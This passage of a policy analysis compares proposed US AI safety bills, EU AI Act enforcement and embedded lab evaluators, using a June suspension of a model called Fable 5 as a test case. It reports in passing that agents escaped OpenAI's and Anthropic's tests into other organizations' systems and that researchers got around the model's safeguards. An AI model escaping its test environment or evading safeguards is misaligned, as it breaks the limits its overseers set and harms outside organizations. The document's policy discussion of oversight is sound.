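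Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could act only after something had gone wrong. If a gang directed a model to attack hospitals, the department might have to wait until ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. The bill is better suited to models that misbehave on their own. It would require labs to keep a working way to shut their models down. An order could restrict a single account rather than all users.

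The bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. That exclusion may not cover the agents that got out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests and into other organizations' systems. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and an agent inside another organization's network has left it, though a lab's lawyers would surely argue that the exclusion still applies.

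*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that shutdown duties were losing support. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that contained a shutdown duty, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined has one.

Anthropic's draft bill drew the angriest response. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would allow blocking orders only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no other agency could suspend a model. The draft includes the blocking power that Anthropic called for in June but makes it hard to use.

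*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the lab, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That seems slightly unfair, because the judge would presumably weigh the costs of an order only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Calvin makes a stronger point when he says that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, since it would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending one.

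The draft makes more sense as a reaction to June, when Anthropic lost its newest models to a letter on a Friday evening. After that, the company would naturally want a judge involved next time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government that cannot enforce rules against anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the company had turned its existing ideas into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see them as a bill, and that the text left out some things the company would like to become law.

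The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would take most of the decision away from both officials and labs. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The other bills allow a release unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Under this bill, Congress would decide in advance that certain traits are too dangerous, so a lab could not defend its model by showing that its safeguards work.

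Someone would still have to decide whether a particular model had a forbidden trait. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalize AI that people already use. A statutory ban normally lasts until Congress repeals it, so a badly drawn definition could stay in force for a long time. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

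### The June suspension under three proposals

These differences would have mattered a great deal during the June suspension if one of the proposals had already been law. Commerce restricted Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its release, and lifted the controls on June 30.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have tested Fable 5 before June 9. It would probably have given a good report, because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. After Amazon's researchers got around some of those safeguards, CAISI could have recommended a fix, but the model would have stayed online for the roughly two weeks Anthropic took to build one. However, the blueprint's ban on blocking releases applies to CAISI, so Lutnick could presumably still have used his export powers, with the same result.

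Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order on June 12 if Fable 5 was above the computing threshold. He would have had to name the danger, say what would end the order and describe any fix that would remove the risk. He would also have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, or explain in writing why there was no time. Congress would have received a copy by June 15. The order could have covered everyone or only certain users, so Americans would not have had to lose access to the model by accident.

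Anthropic could then have asked for a hearing at Commerce, where the department would have had to show adequate evidence. Lutnick might have struggled to do so. Under the bill, help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and Anthropic says eight other models could produce the same exploit. A government lawyer could have answered that a separate clause, which excuses a model for giving out public information, does not treat information from other AI models as public. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, and an official who works for Lutnick could have decided how to apply them.

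If Anthropic had applied on June 15, Commerce could have taken until July 15 to decide. With no application, the provisional order could have lasted until July 27. Either way, no judge could have reviewed the order in that time unless Anthropic challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. The company could also have applied to have the order lifted once its new classifier was ready at the end of June, and Commerce would have had 14 days to answer. So the statute could easily have kept Fable 5 offline for longer than the actual 18 days, though everyone would have known what Anthropic had to do to get it back.

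Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to go to court, and Fable 5 would probably have stayed online in the meantime. In March, Judge Lin ruled on Anthropic's request for temporary relief 17 days after the company sued. At that pace, a ruling would have come on June 29, the day before Commerce gave up the controls. The department would probably have lost, because a few minor flaws and one working exploit fall far short of a billion dollars in damage.

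Suppose instead that someone had found a universal jailbreak and a gang was using it on hospitals. The FRONTIER Act would have let Commerce take the model down that night. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the decision would have been up to Anthropic. Under Anthropic's draft, the timing would have depended on how quickly a judge could read the evidence. In emergencies like this, federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and one issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days. Congress could similarly let Commerce suspend a model at once but make the order lapse after two weeks unless a judge extends it. This would have worked better in both June scenarios than any of the three proposals.

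The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the real events, because no listed incident had happened.

### State laws and preemption

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois lawmakers approved SB 315 in 2026. All three require the biggest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. CSIS finds that Illinois goes furthest because it requires outside audits, which are optional in California and New York. These laws make labs explain how they manage risk, but they don't give a state official the job of approving releases.

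Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration has wanted it for some time. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it, and that December an executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court. The best argument for preemption is that a lab releases the same model in every state and can't sensibly follow 50 different definitions of a dangerous model.

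The federal proposals would displace different amounts of state law. The Great American AI Act would override any state law that specifically targets the development of AI models, although that clause would expire after three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the act could displace all three state frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date. It would leave states free to protect children, enforce civil rights and consumer laws, and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

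Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the Great American AI Act was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its preemption clause would still make it do more harm than good. Khan worries that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, labs could go for a while without either.

The FRONTIER Act has this problem. Its preemption clause would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents, and labs would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. In the meantime, a lab that lost control of a model might not have to tell anyone in government. A court might decide that the clause spares existing laws because it refers to "new substantive obligations", but the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026)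 from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that delays preemption until the federal rules are in force.

The labs have taken different positions. OpenAI supports preempting state laws once Congress has passed a comprehensive framework. In a June statement carried by the Miami Herald (*Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*), Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. Four months later, its own draft contained a preemption clause that the company admitted was "not precise enough".

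### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers only on August 2, 2026. It therefore could not have used these powers against Fable 5 in June. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

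The Commission decides based on whether a developer has met published duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or hire experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. The biggest contrast with Commerce in June is that a developer can find out in advance what the Commission will require.

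Europe's rules are also broader than the American bills. CSIS notes that they cover models trained with less computing power, that officials can add smaller models individually, and that the harms they address include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The rules would not have helped with the Pentagon's dispute, however, because the AI Act doesn't apply to military uses.

The AI Act may soon face its first real test. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within weeks, over the agents that escaped during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such testing because the Act exempts research. If they are right, Europe has few rules for what a lab does with a model before it goes on sale, despite having detailed rules for models already on the market.

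### Evaluators inside the labs

While Congress waits, two labs have given outsiders access by contract. Anthropic has given six METR staff members employee-like access, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside big banks. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

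An evaluator with an employee's access to a lab may come across a worrying experiment that nobody meant to publish, while an outside tester sees the model that the lab chooses to hand over. But neither can stop a release. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas an evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous can only tell the company and later the public, perhaps after the release. The lab can also decline to renew the arrangement.

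The FRONTIER Act would make evaluators more like the examiners in Anthropic's comparison. The largest labs would have to hire an organization licensed by Commerce and show it unredacted records, with fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing. The organization would report to Commerce and the lab at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it couldn't block the model itself but would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who could then suspend the model.

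Anthropic's draft has a similar 72-hour rule, but evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock predicts that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its annual compliance audits. That rule stops a lab from paying for a particular result but not from choosing an evaluator with a reputation for leniency, and licensing helps only if Commerce is willing to revoke licenses.

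### Changing what is lawful

All of this would do almost nothing to settle the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act even excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. To settle the dispute, Congress would have to change what the military may lawfully do. An "any lawful use" clause would then permit less, without anyone renegotiating a contract.

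The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, for example, which the House passed by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal records that they would otherwise need a court's permission to demand. Under such a law, a defense intelligence office could not buy the location histories of a million Americans, even if its contract with an AI lab allowed it to analyze them. It would have to persuade a judge to get a particular person's records. But the bill covered only purchases, so an agency could still have used a model to profile people from data it already held.

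Congress has done less about autonomous weapons. It usually sets such limits in the annual defense authorization act, because it has passed one every year for more than six decades. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 states as US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action. Neither provision stops the Pentagon from building a weapon that picks its own targets.

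A stronger provision could copy the directive's existing rules into a statute. The Department's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute, so this would prevent it from waiving the senior review of new autonomous weapons. Officials would still decide how much human judgment was appropriate for each weapon, but they could not quietly drop the review. Courts rarely hear disputes over weapons, so Congress would have to do most of the enforcement through reports and budgets.

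Supporters of the sovereign AI doctrine have little reason to object to such laws. Public institutions would decide what the military may do, which would largely answer Hegseth's complaint about a vendor making military rules. Anthropic would also have less to refuse. Officials who want the decision to stay inside the Department have the most reason to object.

### Can Congress do this well?

Congress can set the procedure for overseeing AI in law and let an agency update the technical rules, as it has done for drugs and aircraft. A statute that described dangerous models in technical detail would be out of date before anyone could enforce it. Labs released several new models between July, when the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, and December, when the bill was a month from expiring. The bill would have Commerce review its requirements for safety frameworks every year. Anthropic's draft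 would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, which Hashim calls indefensible given what the company says about the pace of AI.

IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that House Democrats were planning to create a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, if they won back the chamber.

Officials may also know too little to use the powers a law gives them. Khan observes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it measures. Money would help, and the Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay experts more than the usual federal salary. The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the testing to private organizations, but Khan suggests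 that with only about five frontier labs, a government team might be faster and more independent. Judges know even less about AI than officials do, though they are used to hearing experts disagree.

Lack of expertise is also a poor argument against passing a law. The officials who restricted Fable 5 lacked the same expertise, and they didn't have to write down their reasons.

The hardest objection to answer is that the biggest labs will shape the rules. Two have already drafted their own. Compliance costs that a giant company can easily afford could keep a smaller one out of the market, and an agency that depends on labs for technical knowledge may come to share their views. In late October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. The report is thin,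 but if it is right, one company can delay a law that would bind all the labs.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry objections to the Great American AI Act's audits and data-sharing rules, but the sponsors kept compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act. To limit the burden on small firms, the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

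Labs also have a lot of influence when there is no law. Anthropic settled the June dispute in daily private talks with Commerce, and selected companies commented on the White House's evaluation framework before it was final. Everyone else can at least read a bill. Within days of Politico publishing Anthropic's draft, critics had gone through it clause by clause and the company had promised to rewrite part of it. Nobody outside the briefings has been able to scrutinize the White House's framework in this way.
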